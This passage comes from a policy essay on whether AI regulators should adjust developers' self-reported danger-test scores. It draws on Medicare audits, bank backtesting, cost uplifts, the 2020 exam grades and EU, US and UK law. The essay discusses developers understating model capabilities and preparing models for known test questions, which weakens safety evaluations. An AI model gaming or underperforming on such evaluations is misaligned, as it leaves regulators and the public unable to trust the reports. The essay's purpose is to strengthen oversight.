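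According to the order, which takes its background facts mainly from Humana's complaint, CMS told commenters who asked to see the study that it had misplaced it. The agency repeated the work, then abandoned it after criticism. The judge did not decide whether extrapolation is unfair or whether the law requires an offset.

The government appealed, arguing in *Defendants' Opening Brief* (2026) that the proposal gave enough notice. A group of economists and health policy scholars supports the rule, according to AGG, the law firm that filed their brief. The Fifth Circuit appeals court scheduled a hearing in *Humana v. Kennedy* (2026) for 5 October 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

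Meanwhile, CMS started again on 16 November 2026, when it proposed changes to the audits, which it expects to collect about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). That sum would be hard to reach without some form of extrapolation. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the audit changes are part of a wider anti-fraud proposal that CMS says would save $90 billion over ten years.

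An AI regulator could make the mistake the insurers complained of. Suppose it chose the trigger of 55 in the opening example from the scores developers reported for models it considered worrying. If those scores were 10 points too low, the trigger was too low as well. Adding 10 points to new reports without moving the trigger would then hold developers to a stricter standard than the regulator intended.

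Delay has weakened the audits further. *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage RADV Audit Plans*, by the nursing home trade association AHCA/NCAL, reports that CMS expected to begin auditing 2020 payments in February 2026 and to recover money soon from audits covering 2011 to 2013. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a penalty after 15 years deters about a fifth as much as an immediate one.

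### Counting a bank's misses

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital, which is their owners' money, to absorb losses. Regulators let many of them estimate the risk with their own models. A low estimate lets a bank hold less capital, which saves it money.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which agrees international standards for national regulators to adopt, has required a check on these estimates since the 1990s. Each day the bank forecasts a loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors then count the misses, the days when the loss was larger than forecast, over the last 250 trading days, roughly a year. An accurate model should produce two or three misses.

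The number of misses sets a multiplier, which the bank applies to its model's estimate of risk to find how much capital to hold. The table gives the multipliers in the committee's current standard. The last two columns show how often each result would occur for an accurate model and for one that misses twice as often as it should, assuming that misses on different days are independent.

| Misses in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Accurate model | Twice as many misses |
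|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Yellow | 1.70 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 1.76 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 1.83 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 1.88 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Yellow | 1.92 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.02% | 3.0% |

If a bank's model estimates the risk at $400 million, the bank must hold $600 million after four misses and $732 million after seven. The older version of the rule has the same zones but multipliers from 3 to 4, so the worst record raises the requirement by a third in both versions.

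The multiplier combines two corrections. The first is a minimum of 1.5, which applies to every bank whatever its record and allows for what models leave out. The second is an amount added to that minimum based on the bank's own misses. Misses drop out of the count after a year, so a bank can remove the added amount by forecasting better.

The zones reflect how hard it is to tell bad luck from an inaccurate model. An accurate model lands in the yellow zone about one year in nine, so supervisors can waive the increase, but the bank must show that its model is sound. An accurate model reaches the red zone only about once in 4,000 years, so supervisors there presume the model is flawed. A trading desk with more than 12 misses in a year loses permission to use its model.

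The test is still weak, since a model with twice the permitted rate of misses stays in the green zone 44% of the time. A bank can also fail it because of events nobody could have forecast, as when the pandemic disrupted financial markets in early 2020 and many banks' losses exceeded their forecasts. The European Central Bank temporarily lowered a separate multiplier that it sets for each bank, to offset the increase from the extra misses. This let it relieve the banks while keeping the rule, but Ofqual had no equivalent adjustment once students had their grades.

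Banks had complained from the start, mainly that the original minimum multiplier of 3 was much too high. The committee kept the multiplier, and it also kept the three zones when it rewrote the rest of the standard decades later.

### A limit on what a model can save

Counting misses works for trading because there is a new result every day, but it works poorly for loans to large, reliable borrowers because years may pass without a default. In the decade after the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee found that banks' models produced very different capital requirements for the same loans, and that actual differences in risk didn't explain all of the variation.

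In 2017 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agreed on an output floor, which limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own risk models. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets, the total on which the requirement is based, once with its models and once with the regulators' standard method. It must then use the result from its models or 72.5% of the standard result, whichever is higher.

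Suppose the standard method gives two banks $100 billion each. The first bank's models give $80 billion, which is above the $72.5 billion floor, so it uses that figure. The second bank's models give $40 billion, so it has to use $72.5 billion. The second bank may have safer loans, but the regulator no longer has to find out whether the $40 billion figure is too low by $5 billion or $30 billion.

Several European governments and banks opposed the floor because it would raise requirements most for banks with large amounts of low-risk lending, such as mortgages. The 72.5% level was a compromise, and the committee allowed a phase-in, which it later delayed by a year because of the pandemic. The European Union began at 50% in 2025 and will reach 72.5% in 2030.

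A floor doesn't require a record of past misses, so it suits risks too rare to produce one. But it requires a standard method that the firm doesn't control. For AI, that would mean a common danger test, run or supervised by outsiders, and a limit on how far a developer's own score could fall below the test's. If the common test scored a model at 60 for danger and the limit were 10 points, a developer that reported 35 would be treated as if it had reported 50.

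### Adding to the cost of public projects

British officials who want to build a railway or a hospital have to estimate its cost in a business case. A low estimate makes the project more likely to win approval, and the officials may have changed jobs by the time the bills arrive. The Treasury calls the tendency to underestimate costs and delays "optimism bias", and since 2003 its guidance has told departments to add a percentage to their estimates to correct for it.

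The percentages came from a 2002 study by the consultants Mott MacDonald, who compared early estimates with the results of 50 large public projects from the previous 20 years. The Treasury's guidance gives an upper and a lower figure for each type of project.

| Type of project | Upper uplift to capital cost | Lower uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% |
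| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 10% |

Officials start from the upper figure. They then reduce it as they show that they have dealt with the causes of past overruns, such as a poorly defined specification or unknown ground conditions. The calculation is roughly:

uplift = upper figure × (1 − share of the past causes dealt with)

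A £100 million estimate for a difficult tunnel would first be raised by 66%, to £166 million. If surveys and a firm design dealt with the causes of half the past overruns, the uplift would fall to 33% and the estimate to £133 million. Even if all the causes were dealt with, the minimum uplift of 6% would still add £6 million. The guidance requires clear evidence for each reduction and recommends independent review, because officials who want a smaller uplift would otherwise be judging their own progress.

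The Department for Transport later used a larger set of completed projects and let the uplift depend on how much risk of an overrun the government would accept. In 2004, its uplift for roads was 15% for an even chance of staying within budget and 32% for an 80% chance. For rail, the uplifts were 40% and 57%. A regulator correcting a danger score would face the same choice. Adding the average understatement gives a figure that is as likely to be too low as too high, so a cautious regulator would add more.

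Critics have worried that a larger budget encourages builders to spend more, and that officials count the same risk twice if their estimate already allows for it. In 2013, ten years after the uplifts began, the National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, still described optimism as a long-standing problem.

Officials have had less reason than insurers or banks to fight the correction. A higher estimate may stop a project they wanted, but they do not pay the extra cost themselves. The correction also comes before anyone has a contract or a promise to lose.

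### What the lasting corrections have in common

The table compares these corrections with the 2020 grades and with AI safety reports as they are now.

| | Verified outcomes | Number of observations | Uniform or individual | Notice in advance | Way to earn a smaller correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare's 5.9% cut | Indirect, by comparison with traditional Medicare | About 35 million members | Uniform | Yes, every year | None |
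| Bank multiplier | Yes, daily | 250 a year for each bank | Both | Yes, as a published table | Fewer misses |
| Treasury uplift | Yes, final costs | 50 projects in the first study | Uniform by type, then individual | Yes, as published percentages | Evidence about the project |
| 2020 grades | Past years only | Up to three years of results for most A-levels | Individual to each school | Partial | None for careful grading |
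| AI safety reports | Few, and mostly for advertised abilities | A handful for each developer | No correction yet | None | None |

A correction can last without being very accurate or tailored to each firm. The Medicare cut is the crudest of the three, and a careful insurer has no way to reduce it, yet it has been in place since 2010. By contrast, a court struck down the audit rule under which CMS tried to recover money from particular insurers based on checks of actual medical records.

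Advance notice seems to explain much of that difference. Insurers know the 5.9% before they set their prices, a bank can look up the penalty for a fifth miss, and officials can read the uplift before they write a business case. By contrast, the 2023 audit rule applied retroactively to payments as far back as 2018, and in 2020 schools saw the full formula only on results day, too late to act on it.

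Advance notice can't be the whole explanation, because the two corrections that failed also imposed larger and more sudden losses. An insurer can spread a 5.9% cut across all its members, and most insurers still received more than traditional Medicare would have cost. A student who lost a university place bore the whole loss. These cases also can't show how often corrections fail, since regulators may have quietly dropped others.

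Ofqual based the 2020 grades on more data than the Treasury uses for its uplifts, and it treated schools more individually than Medicare treats insurers. It did not give full notice, though it could have done so in the spring. It also did not reward schools that had graded carefully, because it had no reliable way to identify them without exam results from 2020, which it could not have obtained.

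AI safety reports lack all of these, as well as the number of observations. A regulator could give notice by publishing its method, but it has too few verified results on any one developer to copy the bank multiplier. The Treasury's approach needs much less data, because it pools projects run by different departments. If outsiders re-tested 50 models from across the industry, a regulator could set an uplift for each type of danger test and reduce it for developers with independently checked evidence of thorough elicitation. A developer with no record could then earn a smaller correction on its first model, but it would have to show the outsiders how it had tested that model, including the tools, time and number of attempts it had allowed.

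## Whether an accurate correction is fair to those it marks down

In September 2020 Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, tried to explain to the House of Commons Education Committee why students had rejected their grades. He gave the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would have a bad day in the exam and get a B. Ofqual's model aimed to reproduce that total, so it had to give 200 students a B without an exam, even though all 1,000 could "quite reasonably" think of themselves as A-grade students.

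The totals match, but many of the individual grades would be wrong. If nothing distinguishes the students beforehand, the model in effect chooses at random which 200 to downgrade. Of those, 80%, or 160, would have got an A in the exam. Of the 800 who keep their A, another 160 would have missed it. That makes 320 wrong grades, compared with 200 if Ofqual had given everyone an A. Teachers' rankings would have helped where some students were stronger than others, but teachers can't predict who will have a bad day.

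A correction to AI danger scores avoids part of this problem because it moves every score rather than only a few. Suppose a developer's scores run 10 points too low, give or take 6. A typical score is off by about 12 points before the correction and 6 after it, so individual results also become more accurate. The problem returns at the trigger, which determines whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

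Inaccuracy alone does not explain the anger, because people put up with inaccurate exams. Ian Mearns, an MP on the committee, suggested that if senior examiners re-marked every paper, up to a quarter of grades might rise. Taylor replied that such errors go in both directions. But a student who does badly in an exam has at least written the answers that were graded. Taylor said that students in 2020 had lacked "the appropriate degree of agency", and another MP quoted students as complaining, "I have got someone else's D".

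*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains the philosopher John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which a result is just because a just process produced it, even if nobody can say independently what the result should have been. An exam comes close to this, since a student's grade is largely whatever they earn on the day. Without the exam, nothing makes it fair that a particular 200 students get a B. Whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon, however, does not depend on the regulator's process. A regulator can therefore defend a correction by showing that it leads to fewer mistakes, which Ofqual could not do for individual students.

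### When a high probability seems too little

Philosophers of law have studied a similar discomfort in court cases. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines that a weaving taxi forces a woman off the road at night. She can see that it is a taxi but not its colour. Red Cab runs 60% of the taxis in town that night and Green Cab runs the rest, so there is a 60% chance that the taxi was Red Cab's. A civil court normally asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not, yet most people feel uneasy about making Red Cab pay. Since Red Cab is a company, the unease can't be due only to sympathy for a person on trial.

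A higher probability does not remove the problem. In Thomson's second case, Tice fires 95 pellets at a man he wants dead, and Simonson, acting independently, fires five. One pellet kills the man, and nobody can tell whose it was. Tice is 95% likely to be the killer, but convicting him of murder on that basis still seems wrong.

Thomson suggests that both cases lack individualized evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness says the taxi looked red, the taxi's being red would explain the testimony. Red Cab's share of the taxis has no such connection to the crash. A court that relied on that share could reach the right verdict only by luck.

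Statistics can be individualized in this sense. Thomson's example is a job applicant who alleges racial discrimination and shows that the employer's workforce has a very different racial makeup from the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection. A developer's record of past gaps is similar evidence. If its engineers habitually give models too little time on danger tests, that habit would explain the past gaps and cause a new one.

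The industry average is closer to Red Cab's share of the taxis, because what other companies do has no effect on this developer's report. A regulator could answer that the same incentives push all developers to inflate their self-assessments. But that argument is weakest for the careful developer, which has resisted those incentives.

Shrinkage combines both sorts of evidence. In the opening example, the correction after two checked reports is 6 points, of which 3.3 come from the developer's own record and 2.7 from the industry average. After twenty reports, the correction is 9 points, with 8.3 from the developer's record and 0.7 from the average. A newcomer's 4-point correction comes entirely from other companies' records. By Thomson's standard, the correction is therefore harder to defend when the developer's record is short, because shrinkage then relies most on the average.

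Enoch, Spectre and Fisher propose a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose a bus causes an accident, and a witness who is right 70% of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. If it had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so. But if the only evidence is that Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses, that evidence would be the same whoever owned this one. Likewise, if only ten of the 1,000 people at a stadium bought tickets, a court that convicted people of gatecrashing just for being there would also convict the ten who paid.

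A statistical correction fails this test. If the developer in the opening example had tested its latest model perfectly, the regulator would still add points to the score.

But Enoch and colleagues do not think that courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask which criminal justice system you would choose for your children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They consider choosing the first a kind of fetishism. They object to statistical evidence because of its effect on incentives. If a court will judge people at the stadium by how the crowd behaved, nobody there has a reason to buy a ticket.

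They add that the incentives are more complicated for a repeat offender. Once someone has a bad record, they have less reason to behave well if courts rely on it, but the prospect of this gives people a reason to avoid a bad record. This agrees with the economic model of developers, in which a fixed deduction did not change how much they inflated their self-assessments, while a deduction based on past gaps reduced the inflation.

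### Whether all evidence is statistical in the end

Some legal scholars reject the distinction between statistical and individual evidence. A witness who is right 70% of the time will misidentify about 30 buses in 100, so a court that believes the witness is also relying on a frequency. The philosopher Ross accepts that any evidence may in some sense be assessed this way, and notes that the literature has no clear account of what makes evidence statistical. On the legal scholars' view, an independent re-test of a new AI model is also statistical evidence with its own error rate, and a regulator should prefer it to a correction only if it is more accurate.

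Thomson can reply that the taxi's colour helped to produce the testimony but not Red Cab's share of the market, even though our confidence that a red taxi caused the witness to see red may well rest on statistics about eyesight. The two sides can agree on that and still disagree about whether the causal link is worth any loss of accuracy. The choice between the two justice systems suggests that a regulator trying to prevent harm should not give up accuracy for the sake of that link.

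Psychologists have found this reluctance in people other than philosophers too, according to Ross. Courts have been less consistent. In 1980 a Michigan appeals court held Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, because Hertz owned 90% of the trucks that fitted the description.

Courts also accept statistics against companies in toxic torts, which are claims that a product or chemical made someone ill. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (Sridharan, 2025) describes how the Texas Supreme Court reasoned about a drug. Suppose 6 in 1,000 people get an illness without taking the drug. If 9 in 1,000 people who take it get ill, the drug accounts for only three of those nine cases, so any one patient's illness probably had another cause. If more than 12 in 1,000 get ill, the drug is the more likely cause. The patient must also rule out other plausible causes,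 usually with a doctor's help. Sridharan considers this evidence statistical too, because it only makes the other causes less likely.

Sridharan thinks courts treat these cases differently from the bus case because in them the company has a chance to answer. A medical expert states a conclusion about the patient's illness, and the company's lawyers can cross-examine the expert. When jurors hear only that Blue Bus owns most of the buses, they have to make other assumptions themselves, such as that its drivers are no better trained than its rivals'. Blue Bus can't dispute those assumptions because it never hears them. The injured person may also have chosen the most damaging statistic available.

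If Sridharan is right, a correction is easier to defend when the developer can see and challenge the data and every assumption behind it. One of those assumptions is that the developer's testers are no better than its competitors'.

### What makes people accept a decision

Psychologists have studied perceived fairness since the 1970s, when John Thibaut and Laurens Walker put volunteers through mock trials under different rules. People rated a trial as fairer when their own side controlled the presentation of evidence than when a court-appointed investigator did, even if they lost. Thibaut and Walker argued that people want control over the evidence because it gives them some control over the result.

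Later work suggested that this was not the only reason. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind and colleagues, the experimenter set students a target to work towards. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Those who spoke too late to change anything still rated the process as fairer than those with no say did, though less fair than those who spoke beforehand did. Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts. Among those who had dealt with either, views of the authorities depended more on whether the process had seemed fair than on the outcome. Lind and Tyler concluded that a fair hearing also shows people that the authorities respect them.

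Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested the two explanations against each other. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which one in each pair they would rather face. The systems differed at random in who made the decision, what rights applicants had, and whether the system wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30% of qualified people. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that someone chose a system.

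| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI advises and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first, then a human decides | 25.7 |
| A human reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

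Any change in the value job seekers placed on a right of appeal was smaller than 3 percentage points between the lowest and highest error rates. If they valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, an appeal should have mattered more to them in systems that made more mistakes. They therefore seem to value a right of appeal partly for its own sake, and a regulator can't expect greater accuracy to make up for the lack of one.

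The experiment is limited because its descriptions omitted how often appeals succeeded, and even the most accurate system wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten. The participants also chose before any system had rejected them, a weakness shared by Ofqual's consultation in April 2020.

Giving people reasons also seems to help. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2025 paper, cites a study in which people were more likely to see a decision as fair when given clear, individual reasons, which also narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. But Ofqual could not have given most students a reason that was about them. For many lowered grades, the accurate explanation would have been that earlier students at the school had done less well than teachers predicted for the current ones.

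The audit had the smallest effect in the table, which may help explain why Ofqual's checks for bias between groups did so little to calm students. An audit can show that a system treats groups alike, but it doesn't give rejected people anything they can do about the decision.

The events of 2020 suggest that the outcome also matters a great deal. After the reversal, students still had no exam and no say in their grades, yet most of the anger subsided once their grades rose. The process had also improved in one respect, because teachers knew the students, and nobody can tell how much of the relief was due to that. The reversal drew complaints too, and by September David Simmonds, an MP on the committee, was hearing more about the consequences of the reversal than about the original A-level results.

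Taylor gave more weight to the process. In the *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, he concluded that no grading system would keep public confidence unless students could "affect their fate" by showing what they knew in a fair test. The higher education think tank HEPI had made a similar complaint before results day in *A-Levels 2020* (2020), which argued that it offended natural justice to reject an appeal against an unfair grade merely because the exam board had followed its own flawed rules.

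### Whether companies can make the students' complaint

Some of the students' case depends on the fact that they are people. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (Mougan and Brand, 2023), which uses student grading as one of its case studies, draws on Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. On this view, it is wrong to give a capable student a low grade to make the national results look right, however many others benefit. The principle does not cover a company itself. It does cover the company's staff, investors and customers, but a delayed product rarely harms any of them as much as losing a university place harms an 18-year-old.

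The developer also has more control than the students had, because it chose how to test its model and wrote the report. Its record is evidence of how it tends to do both. Fairness also depends on how the regulator uses the correction. Enoch and colleagues allow that people may see nothing suspicious in using statistics to decide on precautions against harm. Requiring stronger safeguards is a precaution, but fining a developer for misleading the regulator would be a punishment. A record of past gaps is much too weak to justify a fine, because it can't show that anything is wrong with the new report.

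The public bears the risk if an inflated report stands. Thomson points out that the law demands more certainty when a mistaken verdict would do more harm than a missed one, which is why criminal courts require stronger proof than civil courts. With AI models, missing a danger does the greater harm. Suppose the developer in the opening example has no record. Its corrected score is then 52, with a 33% chance that an outside test would find 55 or more. Requiring stronger safeguards is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model without them would do more than about twice as much harm as imposing them needlessly. If the chance were only 10%, the harm would have to be nine times as great.

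A developer could object that, by this argument, a bad enough imagined catastrophe would justify any safeguard even if its chance were tiny, and the company's record would hardly matter. This is a good objection to a regulator that chooses the size of the catastrophe to suit its decision. It is weaker if the regulator sets the trigger and the acceptable chance of error before any reports arrive, and applies them to every developer.

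The careful developer has a better complaint, because it may lose points when its rivals inflate their reports, or because of tests that a former team ran years ago. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) discusses the usual remedy of adding information to make a rule more individual. A regulator could, for example, take account of the size of the testing team or the hours spent on each test. But most such rules have fixed inputs, so they will always leave out some relevant facts. A developer that had just invented a much better way of testing would be an exception that no formula based on past reports could account for.

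Supporters of a correction can answer that accepting every report is unfair to the careful developer too. If that developer honestly reports 58 and has to pay for safeguards, while a rival with an equally dangerous model reports 48 and does not, the regulator has rewarded the rival. A correction based on each company's own record would reduce the rival's advantage, but applying the same correction to every company would not.

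Allowing a re-test would address much of the complaint. A regulator can treat a corrected score as provisional and let the developer replace it by submitting the model to an independent test. The developer could then influence its own outcome, as Taylor thought students needed to be able to do. But outside testers are scarce, and a small company may not survive a long wait. A hurried re-test could also miss what the model can do and overturn a correction that was right.

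A correction can also look arbitrary, because the result may depend on assumptions that nobody can check. The earlier score of 54 after two checked reports, just under the trigger, assumed that developers' leans typically differ from the industry average by 3 points. If the regulator had assumed 5 points, the weight on the developer's own record would have risen from 33% to 58%:

25 / (25 + 18) = 0.58

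The correction would then be 4 + 0.58 × 6 = 7.5 points, and the score would be 55.5. The same evidence would now require stronger safeguards. With so few verified results, a regulator could defend either assumption. If it chose after seeing which company would benefit, people would reasonably suspect favouritism.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, judged that Ofqual had put avoiding grade inflation ahead of fairness and accuracy for individuals. It argued that, because trust in the government's use of data was already fragile, the model had to exceed existing standards of transparency and accountability to avoid lasting harm to public confidence. Similarly, if an AI regulator lost a public argument over one correction, developers and politicians might also question its ordinary test results.

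### Whose acceptance a regulator needs

A correction can work even if developers dislike it. Insurers have objected to parts of Medicare's system for years and still take part in it. But AI developers control access to their models and know most about how they tested them, so a regulator they regard as hostile would learn less. Developers are more likely to cooperate if a good record or a re-test can lower the correction.

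Courts would care less about whether developers were content than about whether the regulator had the legal power to make the correction, explained it and gave them a proper chance to respond. Medicare's audit rule failed for lack of fair notice, regardless of how accurate it was.

Elected politicians can end a correction without going to court, as ministers did in August 2020, and they tend to hear from the people it marks down. Ofqual's model would have helped the next year's applicants, who would have competed against people with less inflated 2020 grades, but few of them were likely to campaign for it. The benefits of an AI correction would be even harder to see, because nobody can point to a disaster that stronger safeguards prevented, while developers could tell ministers exactly what a delay had cost them.

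The public has the most at stake and would probably have less sympathy for a large AI company than for a student. That sympathy could grow if the correction kept a useful medical tool off the market, or if a re-test showed that the model had been safe. The hiring experiment suggests that people would accept the decision more readily if an official made it, using the formula only as advice, and could hear an appeal. But an official who can overrule the formula could also favour a company.

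## What AI regulators may do with a developer's record

No AI law now in force appears to let a regulator replace a developer's reported score with an adjusted one. In the European Union, however, regulators who doubt a report can demand the evidence behind it, test the model themselves and restrict its sale. Regulators in the United States and Britain can do much less without the developer's agreement.

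### The European Commission's powers

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can start by demanding the records that the Act requires developers to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

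If the documents are not enough, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92* of the AI Act also lets the Commission test a model to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists. That wording allows other reasons, probably including a record of danger scores that turned out too low.

To test a model, the European Commission can ask for its weights (the numbers that training produced), access to the computers that run it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what the testers do, which would make it harder for the developer to collect the questions and prepare its next model for them. The regulation has applied since 10 August 2026, according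 to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may tell a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If past gaps led officials to read a reported 48 as 57, above the trigger of 55, they would still have to test the model before they could require stronger safeguards. The article lets the Commission restrict or recall a model without meeting that condition, as long as the step is "necessary and appropriate", but an estimate from past gaps would be weak support for such a drastic step.

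The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or ignoring a required measure. It also allows fines for incorrect information supplied through negligence. Europe might therefore punish honest but careless under-elicitation, which California's good-faith exemption probably protects.

### Weaker powers in the United States and Britain

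In California, only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, by suing for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can violate the act by failing to follow its own safety framework. If that framework included a promise to allow for past errors in the developer's tests, the state could enforce the promise, but the act doesn't appear to require developers to make one. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, concludes in *Trust but Verify*, its report on the law, that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

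Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits will verify the results of danger tests only if the auditors repeat the tests, instead of just checking that staff followed the company's procedures.

The federal government has relied on an accord signed by six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The vice president said in September that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In December the companies agreed to dates for carrying out the accord (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline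 for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a compliance review by an independent committee of its board.

The companies set no date for finishing the audits, and they choose and pay the auditors. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. A regulator could still use the audits if the auditors repeat developers' danger tests and release the scores.

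Britain has no law on the safety of the most capable models. Its respected testing body, the AI Security Institute, is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims. The committee warns that companies' cooperation doesn't guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". A correction would depend on those differences, but at present the institute could measure one and nobody would have to respond.

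The government has since moved towards the committee's position. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that independent experts should be able to check whether developers manage risks effectively, perhaps from inside the companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He presented this as one of four principles to start an international discussion, not as a bill.

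### Notice, reasons and appeal

If a European regulator relied on an adjusted score, it would have to explain the score. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that AI developers have the same procedural rights as companies under the EU's product-safety rules. Those rules require an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to appeal. Except in urgent cases, the authority must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before it takes the measure.

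Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus supporting evidence. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer could challenge other measures in the EU courts on ordinary grounds, such as faulty reasoning or a failure to explain the decision adequately.

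Shrinkage would make it hard to show a developer all the evidence against it. In the opening example, 2.7 of the 6 points added to the developer's score came from the industry average, which comes from tests of its competitors' models. Many of those results would be confidential. In proceedings for a fine, the regulation allows such material to be shown only to named outside lawyers and experts, who may not pass it on to the developer they work for. The developer could dispute the average through them, but its own engineers could not check the results behind it.

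The Commission may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the model poses an urgent risk of serious damage and appears to breach the Act. A corrected danger score could support the claim of urgency, but it would not by itself show a breach, because a dangerous model may still comply with the Act.

American law would probably require a regulator to give most of its notice in advance. A federal agency with the power to correct scores would normally have to publish its method as a proposed rule and take comments on it. A court struck down Medicare's audit rule for lack of fair notice.

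### Five ways to use a poor record

A regulator can use a developer's record without altering any result. The table lists five possible uses, from the mildest to the strongest.

| Use | Data needed | Who bears an error | How the developer can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the record beside the new report | A few verified results and how testers got them | The developer, through its reputation | Dispute a past gap or publish a reply |
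| Choose whom to audit | A rough order of developers by past gaps | The audited developer, in staff time; the public, if auditors go to the wrong company | Let the audit settle the score |
| Require a wider safety margin | Enough gaps to estimate their usual size and spread | A developer that has improved; the public, if the margin is too small | Dispute the margin, or earn a smaller one through new checks |
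| Place the burden of proof on the developer | Evidence that its reports are unreliable, but no exact figure | The developer, which pays for the proof and waits for it | Supply the proof |
| Change the result | A good estimate of the lean on the same kind of test | The developer, if the correction is too large; the public, if it is too small | Dispute the formula and data, or ask for a re-test |

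**Publishing the record** would mean adding a note beside the reported 48 that the developer's two earlier checked reports were 10 points too low on average. Many readers would add the 10 points and conclude that the model is over the trigger, but the best estimate after shrinkage is only 54. The note should therefore also give the number of checks and the industry average. In Europe, the Commission might have to leave out gaps that reveal business secrets.

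A wrong guess does the least harm when regulators use the record for **choosing whom to audit**, because the audit replaces the guess with a measurement. But past gaps between developers' results and outside testers' results can mislead if developers count results differently. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that when OpenAI measured what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted a refusal as a success, assuming that the model was able to do the task but unwilling. That makes the model look more dangerous. If an outside tester counted refusals as failures, OpenAI would seem to have overstated the danger, and a regulator might send its auditors elsewhere for a reason unrelated to how thorough the tests were. Martino Lena proposes that developers record such choices in a public list run by the AI Office, which could then see which companies are consistent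 outliers.

A wider safety margin can have the same effect on a decision as changing the score. If the threshold for stronger safeguards is 55, a margin of 6 points means the developer needs them once its reported score reaches 49. Adding 6 points to each reported score would let the same models through, but the regulator would then be stating results that nobody measured. With a margin, it claims only that a reported 49 from this developer doesn't give enough assurance, which is true whatever the model's actual score.

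The regulator can also base the margin on how much harm a mistake would do. Under the earlier assumptions, if a developer with two checked reports gave its model a score of 48, the model would have a 44% chance of being over the line. To bring that chance down to 10%, the regulator would need a margin of about 14 points, so any reported score above about 41 would require stronger safeguards. Many models that are really under the line would then need those safeguards too.

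European officials may already have some basis for asking for this. Under the EU's code, developers should consider the accuracy of similar past assessments when they set their own margins. If a developer's past scores had been 10 points too low and it chose a margin of 2 points, the AI Office could ask it to justify the choice.

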